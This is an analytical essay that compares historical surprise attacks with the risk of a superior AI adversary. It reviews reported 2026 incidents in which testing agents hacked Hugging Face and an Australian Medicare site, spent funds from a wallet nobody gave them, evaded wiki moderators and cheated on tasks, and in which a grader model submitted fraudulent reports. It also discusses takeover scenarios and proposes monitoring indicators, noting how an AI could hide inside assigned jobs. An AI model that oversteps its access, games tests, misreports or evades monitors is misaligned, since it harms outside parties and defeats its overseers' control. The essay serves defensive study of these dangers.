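| Cause of past surprises | Does it carry over to AI? | Does a smarter adversary make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| One office controls the estimate | Partly. A developer usually judges its own systems, but outside testers can disagree. | Yes. It has fewer people to mislead. |
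| Nobody combines scattered evidence | Yes. Companies, customers and governments each see a part. | Yes. It can spread out its actions so that each part looks harmless. |
| Different services share an assumption | Yes. Developers use similar methods and tests. | Yes, a great deal. It can use one mistake against all of them. |
| Leaders announce a priority without moving staff and money | Yes. | Not directly. |
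| Officers lose more from a false alarm than from silence | Yes. Pausing a profitable model is expensive. | Yes. It can cause harmless alarms until people stop responding. |
| Those who warn and those who must act have not built up trust | Probably. Many officials have little experience with AI specialists. | Somewhat. It may be able to discredit whoever gives the warning. |
| Plans need more notice than anyone can reliably give | Yes. | Yes, a great deal. It can act faster than people can meet. |

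### Attacks that people had already imagined

The claim about options that nobody has conceived has much less historical support. Before Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7, someone on the defending side had thought of the attack, but the decision-makers either did not believe it would happen or did not act on the idea.

The historical cases are therefore strong evidence about what organizations do with ideas they already have, but weak evidence about strategies no human would think of, because human attackers devised every strategy in the record. Japan's leaders had considered even the atomic bomb.

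A smarter adversary could gain by choosing well among the attacks people have thought of, or by finding new ones. The two effects are easier to separate with numbers. Suppose there are 20 avenues of attack, and the defender has a 95% chance of foreseeing each one, meaning that it takes the avenue seriously enough to prepare. An attacker who chooses at random has a 5% chance of picking an unforeseen avenue. An attacker who knows what the defender expects can go through the list looking for a gap. The chance that there is at least one gap is:

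1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

This attacker doesn't have to invent anything. It only needs to know what the defender believes, as Egypt did in 1973.

The 64% figure assumes that the defender's oversights are independent, so that a defender who misses one avenue is no more likely to miss another. Real oversights tend to cluster because one mistaken assumption can hide several avenues. If the defender always foresaw either all 20 or none, the well-informed attacker would be back to a 5% chance. If half of the 5% chance of missing each avenue instead came from a shared assumption that hides them all, and the remaining oversights were independent, the attacker's chance would be about 42%.

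Better foresight makes a gap in the defense less likely, but a larger number of possible avenues of attack can offset the improvement. If the defender has a 99% chance of foreseeing each of 20 independent avenues, the chance of missing at least one is 18%. With 100 avenues, it rises to 63%.

If there is also one workable avenue that no person has conceived, an attacker who can find it certainly has an option the defender did not foresee, however carefully the defender has studied the other 20. The attack might still fail, since a good lock can stop a burglar nobody expected. But Pearl Harbor and later cases of strategic surprise provide almost no evidence about how often a smarter adversary would find such an avenue.

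Evidence on whether the lesson holds for a smarter adversary has to come from what AI systems do elsewhere. Generous and colleagues point out that American planners could once judge what rivals might invent by what their own scientists could do, and that this may no longer work. They estimate that paying half a dozen experts to produce one long-shot idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for the same problem in minutes, for a few hundred dollars. No theory predicts what 100,000 agents working together on a supercomputer would discover, so Generous and colleagues think the government has to run the experiment to find out.

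They also describe how badly an analyst would have forecast progress in predicting the shapes of proteins. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. This is good evidence that AI can make a forecast of timing obsolete, but weaker evidence that it can find strategies people can't conceive of, because people had chosen the problem and knew what a solution would look like.

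### MIRI and the larger chessboard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, draws a far bleaker conclusion than the history alone supports. MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human, without seeing any human games.

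MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult projects require a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which keeps playing to win and changes its plan whenever the opponent interferes. For a capable system with some goal in the physical world, the obstacles include people who might switch it off or give it a different goal. More resources and control would help it achieve almost any goal.

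According to MIRI, developers cannot ensure that an AI system's goal is good. They train the system by rewarding behavior they can observe, and it may learn a goal that only coincided with what they wanted during training. Similarly, evolution in a sense selected people for having descendants, but people ended up liking sugar and fat, which were once a fair guide to good food.

MIRI borrows its picture of the resulting conflict from Stuart Russell, the author of a standard AI textbook, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines see more and look further ahead than any human player. MIRI thinks the real world would be worse than chess for the weaker side because it offers many more moves. People could anticipate "a hundred different novel attack vectors" and still have covered only a small fraction of the possibilities. MIRI expects a superintelligence to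 stay hidden or make itself indispensable until it could win. It could also prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to work.

Speed adds to the advantage. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments would slow them down. If a weapon would take people nine years of thought and one year of waiting for experiments, the faster scientists would finish the thinking in about eight hours but still have to wait the year. MIRI argues that they would design their work to need fewer tests, as the builders of space probes do, and would prefer to work with very small machines or microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments.

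Recognizing the danger would not be enough either, because if one company stopped, a less careful one would carry on. MIRI's research leaders think the chance of human extinction is above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. They first want an "off switch," meaning the legal and technical means to shut down advanced AI projects quickly, and then a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence.

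In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, a critic objected to its statement that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do it at all. Chess programs took many years to go from passable play to beating the champion. A defender of the essay agreed that the passage was exaggerated. The critic thought that three years with AI systems near the human level would make a takeover only about a third as likely, because people could use those systems in their defense. MIRI's case is strongest if a very large gap in ability opens quickly, and none of the historical cases involved such a gap.

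### Why most tasks may not be like chess

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the view of AI as a rival species. They consider it a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and to remain a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized."

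In slides about the essay, Narayanan answers the chess analogy by arguing that "most tasks aren't like chess." He divides the limits on human ability into three kinds. Computing ability limits chess players, so a machine can far surpass them. Writing has intrinsic limits, which leave less room to be superhuman. Lack of knowledge limits medical researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power. The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that a long chain of causes connects a more capable AI to any effect on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. Many limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, a brilliant program with no authority to move money can't do so unless it finds a way around the rule or persuades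 someone to help.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, control includes giving an AI good aims and having a person approve each decision, but also audits, monitoring, automatic cutoffs, mathematical proof that software does what it should, and giving each system only the access it needs. For policy, the paper favors resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. It opposes trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. It also argues that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence will make things much worse.

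They don't claim AI's effects will be predictable. The harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote in 2025. They want institutions to react quickly to what nobody foresaw, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction."

After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. They still think that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it, and they are somewhat encouraged that the misbehavior came to light before it did serious harm.

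The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes both main points in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that superintelligence is a meaningful concept and is possible, and that control is not enough if a system's aims are wrong. *AI is not normal technology* objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, since gradual change can still produce something new.

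Narayanan and Kapoor's position is most persuasive about AI that is far better than today's but short of superintelligence. They say they do not know what comes after that, and compare planning for it to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They mostly reject the assumption that a superintelligent adversary will appear, and say less about how people would defend themselves against one.

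Whether planning a surprise attack is like chess probably depends on the attack. An AI can check within seconds whether a suspected flaw in a program is real, and try again if it isn't. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves now single out cyberattack as something agents can do autonomously. A new pathogen, by contrast, needs laboratory work, and nobody can rehearse turning a whole country against its government. Attacks that defenders haven't thought of are most likely where an AI can test thousands of ideas with little effort and without anyone noticing, so defenders should rely least on their own foresight there.

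### An adversary that people can copy and test

Israeli officers could not test what Sadat would do when given a chance to attack, but AI developers can run roughly this test on many copies of their own systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, lists the opportunities for oversight in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. People can look for dangerous tendencies before release, monitor a system in use, and investigate after something goes wrong.

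MIRI doubts that inspection, training and testing will work against a superintelligence. The abilities that make a system dangerous are the ones that make it useful, so inspectors won't find a separate part responsible for bad behavior. Developers who train a system to avoid thoughts they consider dangerous may teach it to hide those thoughts instead. Good conduct in tests is also weak evidence of safety, because a system may behave well until it has a real chance to take over, a scenario called the treacherous turn.

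AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model may recognize a test without behaving differently, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic said little about how much this recognition changes its newest model's behavior. But the trend is bad for people who rely on inspection. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

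Tests can still be informative when a system recognizes most of them. Suppose developers stage 1,000 opportunities to misbehave and the system recognizes 950 as tests. If it has a one-in-ten chance of misbehaving each time it believes an opportunity is real, its chance of behaving well in all 50 of the others is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning holds only if the 50 unrecognized tests resemble the situations that matter. A system that would misbehave only to take over a data center might pass up 50 chances to steal a password that wouldn't help it do so.

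The discussion on LessWrong was largely about this question of resemblance. One of MIRI's supporters compared an AI to a dragon that a city raises from infancy. However long people have handled the baby, they will have no experience with a dragon that can burn the city down. The commenter supposed that two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, and that people notice twelve of them early and imagine six more, leaving six they have not prepared for. If each of those six had an independent 10% chance of defeating the safeguards, the chance that at least one would defeat them would be 47%.

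A critic replied that a difference between two settings doesn't show that a method will fail in the second. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic argued that a convincing pessimist has to say which change would break the safeguards and why, and accepted one such reason, that an AI acting against people might misbehave only where it expected to succeed. Testing is an advantage that earlier defenders lacked, but it is least reliable against the strategic adversary that the argument is about.

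### Defenders with AI of their own

Defenders could use AI to help them against a hostile AI. AISI says developers typically have one leading AI agent monitor another, and defenders could also use AI to search for attacks they had not considered. That search would find less if the defenders' AI came from the same developer as the attacker or was trained on the same data, since the two might share blind spots. MIRI also considers it unsound to rely on AI systems with doubtful aims to make a more powerful one safe.

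Even a good defensive AI would mainly help defenders think of possible attacks, which was seldom the problem in the past. If such a system had described Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, to the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, he could have called it imaginary, as he did when a noncommissioned officer raised it. Officers might be even less likely to believe a stranger idea from a machine that could not fully explain its reasoning. Defensive AI can avoid the need to convince people where they let it act without asking, for instance by fixing a software flaw as soon as it finds one.

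### Attackers who were weaker and lost

Surprise attackers in the past were mostly the weaker side, and many later lost. James Wirtz's theory explains both facts. They might seem to count against the analogy with AI, because a superintelligence would be the stronger side and might not need surprise.

A system smarter than its defenders could still be weak in other ways if it ran on computers they owned and could switch off. It would then have the same motive as Hamas or Japan to try a plan that could only succeed against an unready opponent. It might also lose in the end, since people would still control the power stations and most of the world's physical equipment.

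The hope of recovering from a surprise attack depends on what survives it. The United States recovered from Pearl Harbor because its shipyards and factories were far out of Japan's reach. Israel still had nearly all of its army on the evening of October 7. An adversary that planned better would target the means of recovery, and MIRI assumes it would wait until it could act decisively. The historical pattern offers some reassurance about an AI with limited reach, but it would be a poor reason to take risks with one that runs much of the economy.

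### Harm without hostility

Some critics think it is a mistake to describe AI behavior in the language of attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. An AI agent that breaks into a computer to finish a task may have no plan against anyone.

MIRI agrees that an AI doesn't have to be hostile to cause harm, just as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site without hating it. But a system that isn't scheming against its defenders has no reason to feign weakness or wait until the stakes are high, so its early mistakes give defenders much better evidence of what it will do later.

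An agent that tries one route after another toward a goal could still find the gaps in a defense, because it will succeed on any route that people forgot to block. In the example with 20 avenues, an agent that tried them all would find an unguarded one 64% of the time without knowing anything about what the defenders expected. Its failed attempts would leave traces, though, giving defenders a chance to detect it that a careful enemy would not.

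Some familiar ways of predicting an attack also fail against an adversary without human motives. Analysts judge whether an enemy will attack partly from what it wants and fears, and they watch for signs such as field hospitals or departing families. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI outside human control would have different motivations and might be impossible to deter. They say defense planners overlook this because they have always prepared for human opponents.

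### Whether defense can do without foresight

If an AI adversary can find out what its opponents expect, the faults that AI companies and governments already show are reason enough for a defense that does not depend on foreseeing the attack. This argument does not require AI to devise strategies that people could not conceive of, though such strategies would strengthen it.

Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred method seems to conflict with the lesson. They want to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each. They reject what they see as the safety community's assumption that out-of-control agents create an endless list of dangers. Their method requires people to foresee the kind of attack, though not its date or details, and it is a good use of money where the danger is already clear. It doesn't protect against kinds of attack missing from the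 list, for which they would have to rely on the resilience they also argue for.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that AI safety work has focused almost entirely on prevention and on giving systems the right aims, and has neglected resilience. Resilience measures are attractive in practice because they don't require slowing AI development or solving the alignment problem first. They are meant to keep even the worst incidents recoverable and the harm from emergency shutdowns survivable.

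MIRI would argue that people could not recover from losing to a superintelligence. A person playing Stockfish can know they will lose without predicting its moves. On that view, not building the system is the only defense that works without foresight. The history of surprise can't settle whether MIRI is right, because the defenders in it never faced an opponent so much more capable than themselves.

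## The AI incidents of 2026 and the dispute over what they warn of

In 2026, AI companies and outside organizations had to work out what AI agents had done without permission. These agents were far weaker than the superintelligence MIRI describes, and as far as anyone has reported, the incidents did little lasting harm. The incidents can still be studied the way historians study warnings, by asking what people observed, who knew, when they understood it and whom they told.

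### The intrusion into Hugging Face

*Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, describes how a swarm of AI agents broke into part of the company's network and spread through it over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion with AI software that separates real signals from daily noise, then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. An openly available model, running on Hugging Face's own computers, analyzed the log in hours instead of days.

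Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. It assumed that someone had attacked deliberately, and suggested that the attacker had either removed the restrictions from a commercial model or used an open one that had none.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, and the agents had gone looking for the answers. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the agents were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

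OpenAI's later technical report lists the warnings its staff had received. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after a software service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, made repairs and told its manufacturer about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize how the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

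On July 17, OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about agent activity inside its own systems. That activity had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but investigators following up the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and by July 20 the companies knew they were probably investigating the same incident.

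OpenAI first announced that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the FBI also knew of the break-in before OpenAI noticed its own part in it. For at least a week, Hugging Face didn't know who was behind the break-in, and OpenAI, which knew that its agents had been misbehaving, didn't know that they had entered another company's network.

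### Ninety-two days in Australia

The Medicare incident was less dramatic, but the delay was much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

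The breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff there found the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

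About 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to learn what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. The last nine passed inside the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI chose the second, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement, reports that the company wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A known contact at Services Australia might have shortened the third delay, just as a known contact at the Democratic National Committee might have helped the FBI agent who called its switchboard in 2015.

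Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The complaint is fair for the 29 days. The more basic problem is that OpenAI did not know during the first 54 days that there was anything to report.

### Nineteen published cases

By October 16, OpenAI had published accounts of 19 cases in which its models did something unauthorized. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the earliest happened in January and the latest on October 6, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In another, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, which OpenAI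 discovered in September.

In both cases, the models left evidence in plain English. Their written reasoning included questions about whether the actions were ethical or permitted. The model that spent the cryptocurrency concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned." A separate AI model that graded the hospital task did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

The number of runs helps explain why people missed such passages. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one harmless run in a million, two billion runs would produce 2,000 false alarms. After July, OpenAI's reviewers had a much better idea of what to look for, so their success in August and September does not show that they would have found the same cases in June.

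Outsiders found some incidents first. Beginning in mid-May, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from web addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who documented the case took this as a sign that employees had found out. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also said it was past time to set standards for such disclosures.

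Similarity between incidents is a poor reason not to disclose them all. A single intrusion might be an accident, so people outside the company need to see several of the same kind to recognize a tendency, and they can't if the company publishes only one example of each kind. The moderators also needed to know who was editing their site.

On September 16, OpenAI introduced a more systematic disclosure policy and published six cases of AI misbehavior. It said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

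The count of 19 is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its competitors. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing. A company would have a shorter list if it never searched its old records, or if it searched them but didn't disclose the results. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those confined to their own systems.

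### The comparison with 2001

Jen Easterly led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025 and had worked in counterterrorism before that. In an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she compared the summer's incidents with the reports that reached American officials before September 11. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time of the attacks, later said the system had been "blinking red."

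Easterly cites the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic agent used invented identities to try to trick a person into running malicious code. She argues that people easily dismiss such events because none caused serious harm. In her view, institutions usually have the signs of a coming disaster but fail to put them together in a way that makes anyone act. She also cites the space shuttle Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed specific warnings. She proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials.

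The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, less than a week after OpenAI's announcement. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which at least one in six of the leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. This is better evidence than the intrusion alone, because if models cheat that often, the agents that broke into Hugging Face for test answers were doing something common on an unusually large scale.

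The House Intelligence Committee made a different comparison in its August 2026 review of the 9/11 Commission report. The review quotes Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who testified that AI presents a challenge similar to the failure of imagination before September 11 because "the most important data points come from outside government." The Medicare breach supports his point, since for about a month only employees of an American company knew of an intrusion into an Australian government system.

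One of the committee's 20 recommendations concerns the "black swan" risks of AI, meaning rare and severe events that few people expect. Its main example is terrorists or others using AI models to build weapons, including biological ones. The term doesn't quite fit, because AI companies already test for this danger and try to block it. The danger also differs from the one at Hugging Face, where no person had ordered the attack. Gizmodo estimated that about a tenth of the review dealt with AI, mostly with what people might do with it. A government could follow the recommendation fully and still have no way to learn that an AI company had lost track of its own agents.

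### Lawson's objection

Sean Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated talk of cyber disasters, thinks this use of September 11 gets the history backward. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, Lawson (2026) argues that American officials in the 1990s had overactive imaginations. They pictured so many new technological threats that they did not know which to focus on, and they gave the growing danger from al-Qaeda less attention than it deserved.

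Lawson worked on those threats himself in 1999, when he wrote up cases of chemical and biological terrorism for a database as an intern at a research center in California. Many involved Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had also tried to use anthrax and failed, because biological weapons are very hard to make and spread. Experts had been predicting an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and ten years later nothing like it had happened. Lawson is therefore unimpressed that Philip Bobbitt, a former National Security Council official, used the anniversary to predict a cyberattack and a man-made epidemic, both with the help of AI.

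The 9/11 Commission's findings give Lawson some support. Analysts had applied their methods for preventing surprise attacks to al-Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but never to the use of aircraft as weapons. This is roughly what we would expect if exotic threats were getting too much attention.

But it doesn't show that one kind of work displaced the other. The Federal Aviation Administration wrote down the possibility of a suicide hijacking, and airlines resisted new security measures because of their cost. CIA officers opened the cable about Nawaf al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and did nothing. A government with no interest in cyberterrorism could have made all these mistakes, so distraction was probably a contributing cause at most.

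Lawson's objection also works better against Bobbitt and the House committee than against Easterly. They warn mainly of attacks that nobody has yet carried out, whereas she starts from what AI agents had already done. He accuses her of repeating the AI industry's story about "rogue agents." The companies did supply many of the facts, but Hugging Face, the Australian government and the researchers who studied the German wiki had no obvious reason to make OpenAI's models look powerful.

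He may still be right about distraction in another way, because talk of rogue machines can draw attention away from ordinary carelessness. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies blamed much of the trouble on small operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and on very hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. OpenAI's chronology begins with such a task, a spreadsheet exercise that required files the agent could not reach. Correcting those mistakes would be worthwhile even if fears of an AI catastrophe proved groundless.

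### Which historical ideas fit

Scattered evidence fits best because, as in 2001, two organizations held different parts of the story and did not put them together, even though they were in contact. But some of those present when FBI and CIA staff met in New York in June 2001 withheld important facts. Nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face seems to have known what the other side needed when OpenAI made contact on July 17. Rules requiring companies to share what they know would not have helped with that conversation, though they would have helped with the Medicare breach.

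"Failure of imagination" fits less well. Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting," and OpenAI was running the test because it thought its models might be capable of dangerous hacking. People had imagined the attack, but apparently not that it might come from a routine test with no attacker behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about neglected precautions fits better.

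In early July, OpenAI's responders competently fixed a compromised piece of software within two days. But the larger problem was the agents' persistence and coordination, which remained after the repair. Managers at the hospital that lost its computers for 67 hours similarly saw a broken part and missed what it revealed about the system. In Lanir's terms, OpenAI treated the incident as a situational surprise, when it should have changed the company's picture of what its agents would do.

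Ideas about deliberate deception hardly fit the Hugging Face case. Axelrod's patient attacker saves its best resource for high stakes, whereas these agents used whatever they found to get the answers to a test. A system waiting for a real chance to seize control would have had good reason not to draw attention to itself this way.

Harmless outcomes do make incidents easy to dismiss, as Easterly argues, but they are also evidence of how often such incidents cause serious harm. If we start out thinking that the rate is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand, 19 harmless incidents lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 12%. This calculation treats the incidents as independent. If many came from similar models making the same mistake in the same few weeks, and the 19 together provided only as much evidence as five independent incidents, the probability would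 still be about 37%. We can't infer much from either figure about next year's models, which may be able to do more damage when they misbehave.

### Reading a warning before the outcome is known

OpenAI acknowledges that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight changes how some of these signals look more than others. The June 27 alert looks alarming now, but we do not know how many similar alerts the same staff received that month, or how many were false alarms. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so odd activity from them was weak evidence that anything had gone wrong. The July 5 discovery was much stronger evidence, even without knowing what would happen to Hugging Face, because no test was supposed to give agents administrator-level control of a service that OpenAI itself relied on. OpenAI's decision to resume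 testing two days later is therefore harder to defend than its decision to let the test continue in June.

No one yet knows which of the 2026 incidents, if any, warn of a catastrophe. In Wohlstetter's account, a historian can pick out the signals before Pearl Harbor because the attack has already happened. Easterly's comparisons also all end in disaster, so they don't show how often similar warnings led to nothing.

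We can judge each incident by how well it distinguishes between two competing explanations. One is that careless testing caused most of the trouble and better procedures will stop it. The other is that developers are training systems to pursue goals in ways that people will find harder and harder to control. Suppose someone gives the second explanation a 20% chance of being right. An incident that is 1.2 times as likely under the second explanation as under the first raises that figure to 23%, while one that is five times as likely raises it to 56%.

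The Hugging Face intrusion is probably closer to the first kind, since both views predict it. OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods is more worrying. According to Axios, one agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. Changes to training might remove what a model had learned from such rewards, but better security around the tests would not.

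Misbehavior that does nothing to complete the assigned task, or that continues after a company has corrected its mistakes, would be even more informative. The October 6 case may be an example. An AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation, months after the Hugging Face intrusion had put the company on guard.

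## Warning and defense when the attack cannot be foreseen

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of one of its services. A rule written beforehand, such as keeping tests off until investigators can explain what the agents did, might have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. Warnings are more useful when defenders have already decided how to respond to each one. But some attacks will come without warning, so defenders also need protection that doesn't depend on it.

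### Indicators for one danger

The 9/11 Commission's four steps were to imagine an attack, choose indicators of it, collect intelligence on those indicators and adopt defenses. People could apply these steps to the danger that an AI system acquires computing capacity nobody assigned to it. A misaligned system could use that capacity to run more copies of itself and to keep running after its developers tried to switch it off.

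The system might use idle processors in its developer's data center, run work on a customer's account or rent servers. The Commission thought a red team should ask what the plotters would find hardest. For a large AI model, the hardest part is probably hiding its use of resources, because it needs many specialized chips, a lot of electricity and someone to pay the bill. Good indicators would include records of computing jobs, electricity meters and invoices, as well as what the system writes.

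| Possible indicator | Who would see it | Decision it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Processors are busy, but no registered job accounts for the work | The developer's infrastructure staff | Stop the work automatically, keep a copy for study and look for its owner |
| An agent's access key is in use on an unfamiliar machine | The developer's security staff | Cancel that key and every other key the agent could read |
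| A cloud customer's usage jumps and the customer can't explain it | The cloud provider | Freeze new servers on the account until a person confirms the order |
| A transfer about as large as the model's own files leaves the network | The developer's network staff | Block it, pause every job that uses the model and notify the government |
| Two organizations see the same unexplained activity | Only someone who receives reports from both | Put the two security teams in touch within the hour |

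An AI that controls a computer may be able to alter the computer's logs, so at least one measurement should come from equipment the AI cannot reach, such as an electricity meter on a separate network.

Good record-keeping is part of collecting this information. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation. If the system's records are complete, any model output from a job missing from them is suspicious.

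A defense that blocks most attempts also makes the remaining signals much stronger. Suppose an AI takes computing capacity once in 500 weeks and leaves one unregistered job behind. If engineers forget to register 200 jobs a week, only about 1 in 100,000 unregistered jobs is the AI's, and the staff will soon stop looking. If the data center refuses to run unregistered work, and a harmless job slips through only once in ten weeks, 1 in 51 is the AI's.

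These indicators still leave a serious gap, because a system could do its own work inside a job that people had assigned it, and the register would look normal. An AI that knew what its overseers measured would probably prefer this method.

### A weekly council

The last indicator in the table requires someone to combine reports from different organizations, which nobody did in July 2026. In an essay reprinted by the Oman Observer, Jen Easterly proposes an AI risks council that would do this every week. Technical leaders from the main American AI companies would meet with top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind them might be.

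Each meeting would produce a classified assessment giving the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in the council's knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. A single senior White House official would receive it and have the authority to order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this would require no new agency or law. Her former agency had already persuaded rival technology companies to share information about threats, though she admits the effort was imperfect and lacked a regular schedule and real consequences.

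Such a council might have helped with the Medicare breach. It would have met about four times between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and the company's email to the Australian government, and a member could have asked why nobody had contacted the government. But no law required disclosure, so OpenAI could also have chosen not to tell the council. The council could not have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach.

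The council would also have some of the known side effects of intelligence reform. People who look every week for a plausible story about a danger will usually find one. If one story in 1,000 is true, the official will read about 19 years of assessments for each real danger, and may stop taking them seriously well before then. Sending every assessment to one person would also put that official in the position Eli Zeira held in Israel in 1973. The companies build their systems in similar ways, so they may share mistaken assumptions. The moderators of a small German wiki would have no seat on the council, and many likely targets would never see the assessments because they would be classified.

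The council is still worth trying, because nobody else has the job of combining this evidence. It would work better with a legal duty to report incidents and a second official who could order tests independently. The members should also agree on indicators and responses in advance. Most meetings could then be a short review of the indicators, and a new theory of catastrophe would be unusual enough to get attention.

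### Officials in a simulated crisis

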